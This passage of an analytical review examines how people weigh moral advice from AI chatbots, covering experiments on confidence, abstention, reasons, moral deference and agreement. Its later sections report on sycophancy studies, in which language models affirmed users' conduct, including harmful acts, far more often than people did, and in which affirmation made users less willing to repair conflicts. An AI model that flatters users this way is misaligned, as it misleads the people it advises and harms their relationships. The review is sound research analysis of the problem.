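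This interpretation could also explain why a bad record reduced an advisor's influence in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, when participants had feedback, but not here. Someone who knows little physics cannot tell whether an explanation is right by reading it, so they have to rely on the advisor's record. The record matters less for an argument about keeping a promise to an uncle, because almost anyone can assess it.

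Other features of the study may also have helped the AI keep its influence. The advice about potted plants was a failure of common sense rather than of moral judgment, and participants may have seen it as a glitch. They also believed that the researchers were still working on the system, so they had some reason to expect uneven advice. The chatbot might have lost more influence if it had repeatedly recommended cruelty instead of dancing.

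Testing recommendations given without reasons would help to separate the explanations, because people would have no argument to assess. If these recommendations were equally influential whether the advisor's earlier answers had been useful or absurd, that would be strong evidence that people were ignoring the advisor's record.

### Warnings, hedges and silence

An AI advisor can also show uncertainty by saying so or declining to answer. General warnings do not seem to be enough. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but without feedback nearly 90% followed it on questions they were unsure about.

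Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people in the US to plan events such as a camping trip, with the option of seeing advice from GPT-4. Participants saw a similar warning that AI systems can make mistakes, with a suggestion to check important information. The researchers had removed a key step from each piece of advice. Only 15% of the plans by people who took the advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who declined it. People chose whether to take the advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Neither paper compared participants who saw a warning with participants who didn't, so the warnings may have helped a little.

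More specific hedging may work better. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people looking up information relied less on an AI system when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. A hedge on a factual question prompts users to look for the answer elsewhere, but they may have no other source to check on a moral question.

#### Declining to answer

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI that sometimes gave no advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing the AI's response. They never learned which choices were right. For some participants, the AI showed only "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told these participants that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial.

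The effect of the AI's earlier abstention on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice, depended on how expert people considered themselves. The 30% who rated their financial skills highest adopted the AI's recommendation in 53% of their responses if it had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the rest, the figures were 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think abstention spared confident people the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own.

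The comparison has a possible confound, though. In the two cases where the AI abstained for one group, it advised the other group to switch to a different good option, even if they had already chosen well. Self-rated experts may have found this annoying, so part of the difference may have come from irritating advice rather than from the appeal of an AI that sometimes abstains.

Chatbots sometimes decline to take sides on moral questions, as ChatGPT did on the trolley problem in 2023. People who think well of their own moral judgment may respond as the self-rated financial experts did. If so, declining some moral questions could make a chatbot more influential on the ones it answers. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily test it.

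#### Users who become surer

Advice can also change how confident users are in themselves. In their second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to plan events with or without AI advice. Those who received advice became more confident in their own planning. They also became more confident in the AI, although nobody had told them whether its advice was good.

In the first study, people who took advice wrote more complete plans, but those who had been more confident in their own ability wrote slightly less complete ones, so self-confidence was a poor guide to how well people did. A similar boost in confidence after moral advice would be harder to correct, because someone who has become surer that a broken promise was justified may never have reason to reconsider, unlike an organiser who arrives at a campsite and finds they forgot to book it.

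### Confidence about facts and confidence about values

These experiments leave the prediction about confident moral advice largely untested. Sah and colleagues varied an advisor's confidence, but used a factual task and a fictional advisor. Jones and colleagues varied an AI's record on factual questions, and the experiments on abstention and users' confidence concerned practical decisions. Landes and colleagues used moral dilemmas, but varied the quality of earlier advice, not how sure the AI sounded. No experiment seems to have compared confident and hesitant versions of the same moral advice from an AI.

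Researchers running such an experiment would have to decide what the AI should be confident about, because moral advice usually mixes facts with values. In the studies by Landes and colleagues, the altruistic advice about the laptop includes a prediction that the uncle's gratitude will bring the seller more fulfilment than the extra money could, and a value judgment that trust and integrity are "values that transcend any monetary gain". GPT-4o stated both without hedging.

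The prediction about fulfilment can be wrong. If the uncle barely says thank you and the seller spends the next month regretting the lost $100, the seller learns that the chatbot was overconfident. With enough predictions of this kind, a researcher could measure the chatbot's calibration by comparing how sure it sounded with how often it was right. But nothing that happens after the sale can show whether integrity matters more than money. A chatbot could still express more or less confidence about this, for example by mentioning that thoughtful people disagree about how much someone should give up to keep a promise, but the researcher would have no success rate to compare that confidence with.

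Users therefore get some feedback on moral advice, but mainly on its factual parts, and it is unclear what they do with it. A user who finds that a chatbot misjudged the uncle may start to doubt its view of promises too. The opposite mistake seems at least as likely. A chatbot that is regularly right about tenancy law could gain undeserved authority on whether it is fair to evict a tenant who has lost their job. Researchers could test this by varying the hedging on facts and values separately within the same reply, then letting some participants discover that the factual part was wrong.

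## Whether the reasons matter or only the recommendation

Someone who follows a chatbot's moral advice may have found its reasons convincing or may simply have taken its word. In the AdviceAI experiment, a chatbot's earlier absurd answers did not detectably reduce its influence, but the experiment did not establish which explanation was correct.

### Two routes to persuasion

Psychologists who study persuasion draw a similar distinction. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman proposed that a message can persuade people by two routes. On the central route, people think about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they give the arguments little thought and rely on a cue such as the speaker's expertise. Petty and Cacioppo later developed this idea in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, where "elaboration" means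 thinking an argument through.

In the 1981 experiment, students heard strong or weak arguments for a position they opposed, from a source with high or low expertise. Macmillan's graph of the results, *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, shows that the strength of the arguments mattered more when the issue affected the students personally, and the source mattered more when it did not. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, reports the same pattern with advertisements, where sports celebrities helped to sell a product mainly to people who had little interest in it.

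According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, attitudes that people form through the central route last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and predict behaviour more reliably. If a chatbot's reasons convince someone to keep a promise, that decision should be more likely to survive a conversation with a sceptical friend.

To test whether the reasons in moral advice influence people, a researcher can keep the recommendation the same and vary the reasons. If the reasons matter, removing them should weaken the advice, and bad reasons should make it ineffective. If people go by the recommendation or its source, neither change should have much effect.

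### Removing the argument

For their May 2023 experiment on the bridge dilemma, Krügel and colleagues chose two of ChatGPT's answers, each with one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument, and deleted the argument for half of the participants. The eight conditions combined two directions of advice, two named sources, and advice with or without an argument. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could recall both the advice and its source.

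| Named source | Argument included | Approved after advice for | Approved after advice against | Adoption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 0.57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 0.59 |

Advice from both sources worked at least as well without an argument as with one. The average adoption share across the two sources was 0.50 with the argument and about 0.57 without it. Given the margin of error, the arguments could have raised adoption by about three percentage points at most, which is good evidence that they did very little to increase it.

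However, participants may have had reasons in mind even when ChatGPT gave none. The bridge dilemma largely supplies its own arguments, since it states that one death would prevent five, and the case against pushing is obvious. A recommendation without reasons may prompt people to reconsider these arguments and give more weight to those that support it. The two-route model allows for this because people on the central route are persuaded by their own thinking about the message.

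#### A cheap way out

Krügel and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. A moral dilemma is distressing because it is a choice between two bad options, and any advice offers an easy way out. People take the advice and afterwards tell themselves that it was sound.

The evidence for this rationalisation comes from ratings that participants gave after their judgments, on scales from 0 to 6. Those who had followed the advice saw less moral authority in ChatGPT than in the moral advisor, but found ChatGPT's advice more plausible. When the advice included its argument, the plausibility ratings were 4.31 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the moral advisor, although the words were the same. The researchers conclude that people who followed ChatGPT could not point to its authority, so they compensated by overrating its advice.

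The same pattern could arise without any rationalisation, because the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. Some people will follow a moral advisor out of respect even when the advice seems doubtful. Fewer will defer to a chatbot in this way, so those who follow it will mostly be people who already found its advice plausible. Among all participants, the ratings were much closer, at 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the moral advisor.

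The experiment also did not measure whether advice brought any relief. The abstract of the published version, *Justification optional*, is more cautious and suggests only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape". In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, a laboratory experiment in Russia, 165 people rated their mood before and after judging 18 dilemmas. Their negative feelings increased by similar amounts whether or not they had heard anyone else's answers. If advice relieves people of a burden, those who heard answers should have felt better than those who didn't. But most of these answers contradicted participants' own views, which may have been stressful in itself.

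### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study by Landes and colleagues also tested bad reasons. Its 663 participants, all in the UK, went through much the same procedure as in the second study, but this time AdviceAI's earlier answers were always useful, and its final advice always recommended the selfish option. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of that advice:

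- **Good reasons.** The advice from the earlier studies, which argued, for example, that an extra $100 from the laptop could pay for future upgrades.
- **No reasons.** A blunt recommendation to sell for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma.
- **Absurd reasons.** A claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, with support from fortune-telling squirrels.

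The restatement made the bare advice as long as the others. This improves on the bridge experiment, where the advice without an argument was also shorter. People can treat the sheer number of arguments as a cue, so a longer reply might persuade them just by looking thorough.

Participants who read the recommendation with good reasons or with none became more selfish by an average of 8.4 points on the 100-point scale, with no reliable difference between the two versions. The recommendation without reasons moved people by 6.94 points. Absurd reasons moved them 6.93 points the other way, towards keeping the promise. The researchers had not predicted this backfire and say it should be interpreted cautiously.

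Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and go along with it if nothing looks wrong. They compare this to the way people use a chatbot for computer code or a tedious email, checking only for obvious faults. This helps explain why AdviceAI's earlier absurd answers did so little harm in the second study. If people check each reply separately, they will accept a sensible reply about the laptop even after absurd ones about potted plants.

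#### Were the good reasons any good?

The evidence that good reasons added nothing is weaker than the evidence that absurd ones did harm. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points and the bare recommendation by 7. That difference could be due to chance, but a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the true difference could be as large as 7 points, which would mean that good reasons doubled the effect.

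People may also have found the reasons unconvincing. In the first study, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. The third study used only selfish advice, because it had produced larger shifts in the second. People who weigh reasons and find them poor will not shift much, so altruistic advice would have been a better test of whether good reasons help.

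Participants who read the good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say that AdviceAI had supported its recommendation well and had made them rethink their answer. Krügel and colleagues' participants similarly found advice more plausible when it came with an argument. But giving reasons did not clearly make the advice more influential in either experiment.

The absurd version is also a poor test of how people respond to ordinary bad reasons. A chatbot is much more likely to offer a fluent, one-sided argument than a story about squirrels, and that argument may favor what the user already wanted to do. People who reject the squirrel story may still accept the one-sided argument, because it has no obvious fault.

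### An AI that explained itself

In the Russian experiment, reasons seemed to matter a great deal. Participants heard answers to 18 moral dilemmas from one of three sources, then gave their own answers aloud. One group was on a video call with six other people, who were working with the researchers and all gave the same prepared answer. The other two groups heard recordings of a synthetic voice, which they believed was an autonomous AI. The voice gave one of these groups only its answer and gave the other a sentence or two of moral justification as well, such as that an option minimised harm. The answers participants heard went against what most people consider right in 12 of the 18 dilemmas.

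The conformity score was the average distance from a set of reference answers, so a lower score means more conformity. It was 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI that explained itself and 1.56 for the AI that did not. The explanation made a large and statistically reliable difference. The AI that explained itself and the human majority did not differ by a statistically reliable amount, though with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

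Participants also wrote down each answer on a private form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people were only going along with the majority in public. In the group that heard the explained AI, only 2.6% differed, so that group's conformity was probably more than politeness.

However, the paper takes its reference answers from a control group whose views the AI was supposed to contradict, yet treats closeness to those answers as conformity to the AI. It also describes the AI's answers as rule-based in one place but suggests elsewhere that the AI pushed people towards outcome-based choices. These inconsistencies make it hard to tell what participants were conforming to.

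If the result is sound, the explanations could still have worked as a cue, with a sentence of philosophy making the AI seem competent whether or not the principle it mentioned convinced anyone. In interviews, people who had heard only the AI's answers tended to call it undertrained or soulless, while people who had heard its explanations credited it with knowledge of moral norms. But one participant remembered a specific argument, that all the people in the dilemma were in the same position, and seems to have reconsidered because of it.

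### Shared values and opposite decisions

A second result appears to support the view that the reasons matter. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the US and the UK filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors and chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

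In one dilemma, someone has to choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. If a participant valued caring for others more than achievement, the researchers assumed that their values favoured the party. The table shows the replies this participant would see, and how often participants chose each type of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
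|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor who shares their values but offers an alternative to the decision those values favour. But the numbers have a simpler explanation. Two of the three advisors recommended the party, and one recommended staying at home. Suppose participants ignored the reasons and, in 40% of cases, leaned towards the option the questionnaire had not predicted. All of those choices would go to the one advisor who recommended it, and the other 60% would split evenly between the remaining two. The result would be 40%, 30% and 30%, almost exactly the split observed.

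This could easily have happened, because the researchers inferred which option each person favoured from general values rather than from what the person would actually do. They had also written a fourth reply, which recommended staying at home for the sake of the career. Showing it alongside the others would have distinguished the two explanations.

Comparing the two advisors who recommended the same option for different reasons is more informative. Participants chose them about equally often, so sharing a person's values gave an advisor no detectable advantage. The study measured whom people would ask for advice, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

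### Reconciling the experiments

That leaves the Russian experiment as the main evidence that explanations make AI advice more influential. One difference is that its advice was more surprising than the advice in the other two experiments. Either answer to the bridge dilemma is believable, and so is advice to sell a laptop to the highest bidder, but the Russian participants heard a machine repeatedly give answers that most people would consider wrong. Without an explanation, the obvious conclusion was that the machine did not work. This fits the "good enough" account if a reason can make otherwise faulty-looking advice seem acceptable but adds little to advice that already looks fine.

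Participants' earlier impressions of AdviceAI may have mattered too. Before it gave a recommendation without reasons, they had seen it give sensible, well-argued answers to other questions, so they may have assumed that it had reasons this time as well. The AI in the Russian experiment had given no such answers.

Another explanation comes from the two-route model. People think harder about arguments when an issue matters to them, and those taking a short online survey about someone else's laptop have little motivation to do so. They probably feel more involved when answering aloud in front of an experimenter. If so, online experiments underestimate how much reasons matter to someone who asks a chatbot about their own marriage or job.

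But the model does not explain the online results very well. It predicts that people who are not very involved will rely on the source, whereas the label experiments found that the source made little difference. Participants seem to have responded to the recommendation itself, with little regard for who made it or why.

### Why philosophers care about the route

Many philosophers think it matters whether a person reaches a moral answer through reasons or by accepting a recommendation, even if the answer is the same. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. Relying on a map seems fine, but something seems to be missing when a person believes that eating meat is wrong only because the app gave that answer.

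Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief. If advice prompts someone to see the reasons for themselves, and those reasons then sustain the belief, they are not deferring. So experiments that give advice without reasons cannot quite prove deference, because participants may have supplied their own. A researcher could tell participants afterwards that a coin toss had decided the recommendation, then ask them to judge again. Those who were deferring to AdviceAI should go back to their first answer.

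Howell sees little wrong with deferring to someone on the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer. He finds it somewhat worse to ask a priest to weigh values one already holds, for instance when deciding whether to lie to parents who ask if they were good parents. He is most troubled when people adopt a new basic value on someone else's word. A chatbot's reply can invite all three kinds of deference at once. The selfish laptop advice included a factual claim, that the uncle would understand, though the chatbot had never met the uncle and was no expert on him.

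#### What deference leaves out

Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that deference can provide moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Understanding why something is wrong involves abilities such as explaining the reasons in one's own words and applying them to similar cases. Someone who learns from an app that it is wrong to hurt animals that cannot reason may not know whether it is also wrong to hurt animals that have no concept of themselves. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills also argues that people who merely defer cannot perform morally worthy actions.

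Howell rejects a version of this last point, arguing that a child who learns from a priest that lying is wrong can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. He also suspects that deference leaves out more than understanding. His character Ursula reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but cannot explain why it is right. She lacks understanding in Hills's sense, yet we admire her. Another character, Urkel, can derive and defend any moral conclusion, but he has no moral intuitions and gets his starting points from the app.

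Howell's explanation is that a belief adopted through deference is isolated from the person's character. A generous person gives reliably, wants to give and feels good about it. Someone who gives only because an app told them to may resent it. Their action shows a wish to do right, which is a virtue, but not generosity.

#### The case for relying on a better judge

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that there is a general problem with taking someone's word on moral questions, which people do whenever they take moral advice. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They would benefit financially from deciding that it is, and knowing about this bias does not tell them how much to correct for it, so it is sensible to ask a friend who has no stake in the matter.

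Some people are also better at applying a moral concept than others. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, which takes practice. A doctor who consults a more experienced colleague does nothing wrong, and may learn to read X-rays better. Sliwa thinks the troubling examples in this debate disturb us for reasons other than the reliance on advice. When someone phones a friend to ask whether to save a drowning child at the cost of a suit, the problem is that they needed to ask.

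The two sides partly agree. Howell accepts that people should often defer, since the alternative may be to do something wrong, but he thinks it would be better still to reach the same belief without deferring. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), on the other side, argues that reliable testimony may be less than ideal, but that this doesn't mean people would do better to ignore it.

#### Do chatbot users defer for good reasons?

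Sliwa's defence depends on the advisor being better placed to judge. A chatbot has one clear advantage over the laptop's owner because it will not get the extra $100. That advantage disappears if the chatbot tends to agree with whoever is asking. Landes and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that language models produce likely text regardless of whether it is true. This objection matters much less for users who assess the reasons themselves, because an argument can be good even if its author is insincere.

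Participants in these experiments do not seem to have considered whether the advisor was better placed to judge. They followed ChatGPT's advice about as much as a philosopher's, even though they considered the philosopher more reliable, and they followed its advice on the bridge dilemma whichever side it took. Sliwa's argument does not justify this kind of deference.

However, the bare recommendation in the third study moved people by only seven points out of 100. It is reasonable for people to give another opinion a little weight even when they know nothing about the advisor, and by the standards of advice research seven points may well be too little. The philosophers' objections apply more clearly to anyone who simply copied the recommendation, and the average does not show how many people did that.

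## Advice that agrees with the user

A chatbot has no stake in its user's quarrels, but this is of little value if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to affirm what users already think or have done. Two findings from studies of human advice help predict the effects of sycophancy, one about how far the advice is from the judge's own answer and the other about how judges decide which advisors to trust.

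### Near and distant advice

People usually give advice less weight the further it is from their first answer. Yaniv reported this distance effect in 2004, and Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, found a similar effect with several advisors. They asked 170 students to date 24 historical events, then showed them each question again with two, four or eight estimates from other students. The students, who earned a bonus for accurate final answers, relied on the estimates near their own and tended to ignore the furthest ones. Their answers would have been more accurate if they had instead ignored the estimates furthest from the group's consensus.

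The same thing happens with persuasive messages. In a 1966 experiment that Yaniv and Milyavsky describe, Bochner and Insko used messages that recommended different amounts of sleep, from eight hours a night down to none. As the recommendation became more extreme, people moved a smaller fraction of the way towards it, thought of more counterarguments and tended to disparage its source.

However, advice that gets less weight can still change a user's opinion more if it is further from what the user already thinks. Suppose a user skipped a brother's wedding after a quarrel and rates that decision 70 out of 100 for rightness. If a chatbot rates it 60 and the user gives this advice a weight of 0.4, the user's rating falls by 4 points. If the chatbot rates it 10 and the user gives this advice a weight of only 0.2, the rating falls by 12.

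The distance effect may also fail for advice that is very close. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, asked 35 students in Germany to estimate the calories in 20 dishes. The students gave a weight of 0.05 to advice that differed from their first estimate by about 31 calories, and 0.17 to advice that differed by about 242 calories. In two further experiments, participants could look at as many extra estimates as they liked before answering again. They also gave distant advice more weight, 0.40 compared with 0.14 in one experiment and 0.22 compared with 0.15 in the other.

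These results fit the distance effect if people give the most weight to advice that is a moderate distance from their own answer. Hütter and Ache cite two studies that found such a peak, and they meant their own "distant" advice to fall near it. Advice close to the judge's answer adds little, and extreme advice is hard to believe. But the evidence that close advice gets low weight is fragile. In two of the three experiments, the result reversed when Hütter and Ache kept the outliers, because the formula for weight becomes unstable when the advice nearly matches the first answer.

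The effect of close advice on confidence seems clearer. According to Hütter and Ache, earlier research found that judges use it to become surer of their answer instead of changing it. In their own second and third experiments, participants were more confident when the advice had been close.

### Agreement as a sign of a good advisor

When nobody reveals the right answers, people tend to trust advisors who agree with them. This can be sensible. If two people answer independently and are both right more often than not, the better the advisor is, the more often they will agree. For a question with two possible answers, where the judge is right with probability q and the advisor with probability a:

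agreement rate = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. Suppose a judge is right 71% of the time. More accurate advisors will agree with this judge more often. An advisor who guesses will agree 50% of the time, one who is right 80% of the time will agree 63% of the time, and a perfect advisor will agree 71% of the time.

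But an advisor who repeats whatever the judge says agrees 100% of the time, more often than the perfect advisor, but is right only 71% of the time. A judge who ranks advisors by agreement will rank this one first.

Agreement is an even worse guide to an advisor's quality for people who are biased about the question. Suppose some moral answers are better than others, and someone choosing between two answers about their own quarrels picks the better one only 40% of the time. A perfect advisor would agree with them 40% of the time and an advisor who guessed at random 50%, so judging by agreement would lead them to prefer the one who guessed.

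*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) tested whether people choose advisors this way. In nine experiments, with 360 people in the final analysis, participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots or when historical events had happened. They first received advice from two computerised advisors in turn, then chose which one to consult on each new question. Without feedback, they leaned towards advisors who tended to agree with them.

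That preference has limits. Even without feedback, participants could to some extent tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. When one advisor was accurate and the other agreeable, participants who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely.

Users get little feedback on moral advice, so the experiments without feedback are the better guide to what they will do. A chatbot's agreement is also weaker evidence than a stranger's answer about dots would be, because the chatbot's view is not independent of the user's. It may tailor its reply to what the user seems to think. Even if it doesn't, it has only the user's account of the quarrel, and the brother might describe the wedding very differently.

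### What weight of advice misses

If these findings apply to AI, people will trust a sycophantic AI and consult it again, and it will mainly make them surer of what they already think. The usual measure of influence cannot detect this increase in confidence.

Suppose the user who missed the wedding rates the decision at 70 and is 60% confident in that rating. The chatbot also rates it at 70. The user keeps the rating, but is now 85% confident in it. The weight of advice is (70 − 70) / (70 − 70), which is undefined, and a researcher who counted switches would record no change.

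The extra 25 points of confidence could still matter later, because people discount advice more when they are confident in their own opinion. The user's sister might then say the decision deserves a 20. If the chat had reduced the weight of her advice from 0.4 to 0.2, the user's rating would fall to 60 instead of 50. The chatbot's influence would appear only in this smaller response to the sister's advice.

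Agreement may also stop people from asking another adviser. In Hütter and Ache's second experiment, participants looked at about 8.8 estimates when the advice was far from their own answer and 7.3 when it was close. The difference in the third experiment was smaller but in the same direction.

Researchers could measure these effects by recording people's confidence before and after the advice, then seeing how they respond to a second advisor who disagrees. They would also need a group that answers twice without advice, since repeating an answer might by itself make people more confident in it.

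### How often chatbots side with the user

The main study of sycophancy in personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 language models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. They gave the models general requests for advice, posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and statements describing potentially harmful acts. On the forum, people describe a conflict and ask others whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the verdict was that the poster was in the wrong.

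| Material | Number of items | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The "49% more often than humans" in the paper's summary is a difference in percentage points, so on general requests the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder gives the range across models as 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

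In one Reddit case, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. In the most popular reply, another person explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while the response from OpenAI's GPT-4o supported the poster. The harmful acts included lying about when a document was sent and copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

The percentages for general requests and harmful acts cover only replies that clearly took a side. For the typical model, that was 885 of 3,027 general requests and 1,432 of 6,560 harmful acts, less than a third of each. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the pattern held when the researchers counted the other replies in different ways. For the Reddit posts, the researchers told the models to output only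 a verdict, which prevented hedging but made the replies unlike normal advice.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date.

#### The comparison with Reddit

The human figures come largely from people answering strangers online. The 0% for the Reddit posts follows from how the researchers selected those posts, and people contribute to that forum to pass judgment. A friend who heard the same story might well be kinder. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who objected that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social interactions. Meng added that people are probably sycophantic too.

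In their July 2026 reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argue that no single human comparison is ideal because people use AI in many roles. They chose outsiders with no stake in the conflict because users often regard AI as a neutral source. They also report that the results held when they used paid online workers' judgments instead of Reddit's. They leave open whether people close to the user would differ from AI more or less than outsiders do.

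The comparison with online workers is a good answer to the worry that Reddit is unusually harsh, but it doesn't show how chatbots compare with friends. That matters for anyone who would otherwise have asked a friend. If the friend would also have said that missing the wedding was fine, asking a chatbot instead changes little.

Researchers could do without a human comparison by giving the chatbot the same quarrel twice, once as told by the user and once as told by the brother. If it told each of them that they were right and the other was wrong, it would be siding with whoever asked.

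### What affirmation did to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and answered questions about who was right and what they should do.

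In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings on a 1-to-7 scale were when the AI affirmed the participant than when it disagreed.

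| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The measure of willingness to repair combined participants' answers to three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing their own behaviour. Participants whom the AI had affirmed were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person (50%, compared with 75% of the others).

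As predicted, people also trusted the AI more when it affirmed them. In the first experiment and the live chat, they trusted its competence 6–8% more and its morality 6–9% more. Participants were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. These differences are modest, but each came from a single reply or conversation.

#### Agreement compared with condemnation

None of the experiments included a neutral AI, because the researchers had found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Every participant received advice and rated the conflict only afterward. The results therefore can't establish how much of the difference between affirmed and condemned participants came from the affirmation, or whether anyone became surer than they were before the advice.

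By a rough calculation from the published differences and percentages, participants whom the AI affirmed gave themselves an average rating of about 5.1 to 5.3 for being in the right in all three experiments. When the AI disagreed, the average was about 3.3 and 3.6 in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, but about 4.2 in the live chat, where people discussed their own. The effect was smaller there because participants still rated themselves near the middle of the scale after eight rounds with an AI instructed to condemn them.

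People may defend their own behaviour more stubbornly than that of a character in a story. Participants in the live chat may also have had a better case, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, whereas the imagined conflicts were ones in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault.

That ambiguity also makes it harder to call the effect on repair harmful. For the imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, and the disagreeing AI would have found fault even with a blameless person. Some of the extra willingness to apologise among people who talked to that AI may have been misplaced.

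The trust results have a similar problem. People might return to an affirming AI because they value its agreement, or they might avoid the other AI because it was unpleasant and unfair. Comparing both with an AI that gave its honest assessment would distinguish these explanations.

#### Tone, source and objectivity

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. This did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Oleksa, in a student thesis with 108 participants, similarly found that people did not give more weight to a warm chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas, but they had hardly noticed the difference in warmth.

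In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply, and the other half believed that an AI had. The first group rated the reply as better and its author as more trustworthy, but it affected both groups' judgments about equally. This matches the earlier label experiments and suggests that flattery from a friend could do similar damage, although the supposed person here was a stranger.

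Affirmation had a larger effect on people who saw the advisor as objective. This is a correlation, and people may have accepted a flattering verdict first and then described its source as fair. Still, participants called the affirming AI "objective" and "honest", and the paper's earlier version reports that they used such terms about as often as participants did for the disagreeing AI. They do not seem to have noticed that the affirming AI was bound to agree.

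The effect on repair may arise because affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Someone who reads several paragraphs about their own needs may not think about what the brother felt at the wedding. If so, affirming replies affect what users consider as well as how sure they are, and the prediction from older research leaves out the first effect.

### When disagreement changes minds

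The distance effect and the preference for agreement both suggest that an AI will have trouble influencing users it contradicts. Yet some experiments have found sizeable effects. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes one in which an AI used evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. Belief fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

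Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes experiments by Hruschka and Appel in which chatbots disagreed with people's deeply held political views. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but afterwards they showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them.

People's initial confidence explains some of the variation. In an exploratory analysis in Oleksa's thesis, people with little confidence in their first answer gave the chatbot's moral advice more weight. In Wolff's fourth experiment, only 13% of people switched when an AI opposed a moral choice they had just made. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, many participants gave up correct factual answers even when they had been almost certain of them.

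The type of question probably explains that contrast better. An AI that disagrees about physics or a conspiracy theory can offer facts the user did not know. In a dispute about the user's own behaviour, the user knows far more about what happened than the AI, and can dismiss its criticism because it wasn't there. In a disagreement about values, the AI has even less new information to offer.

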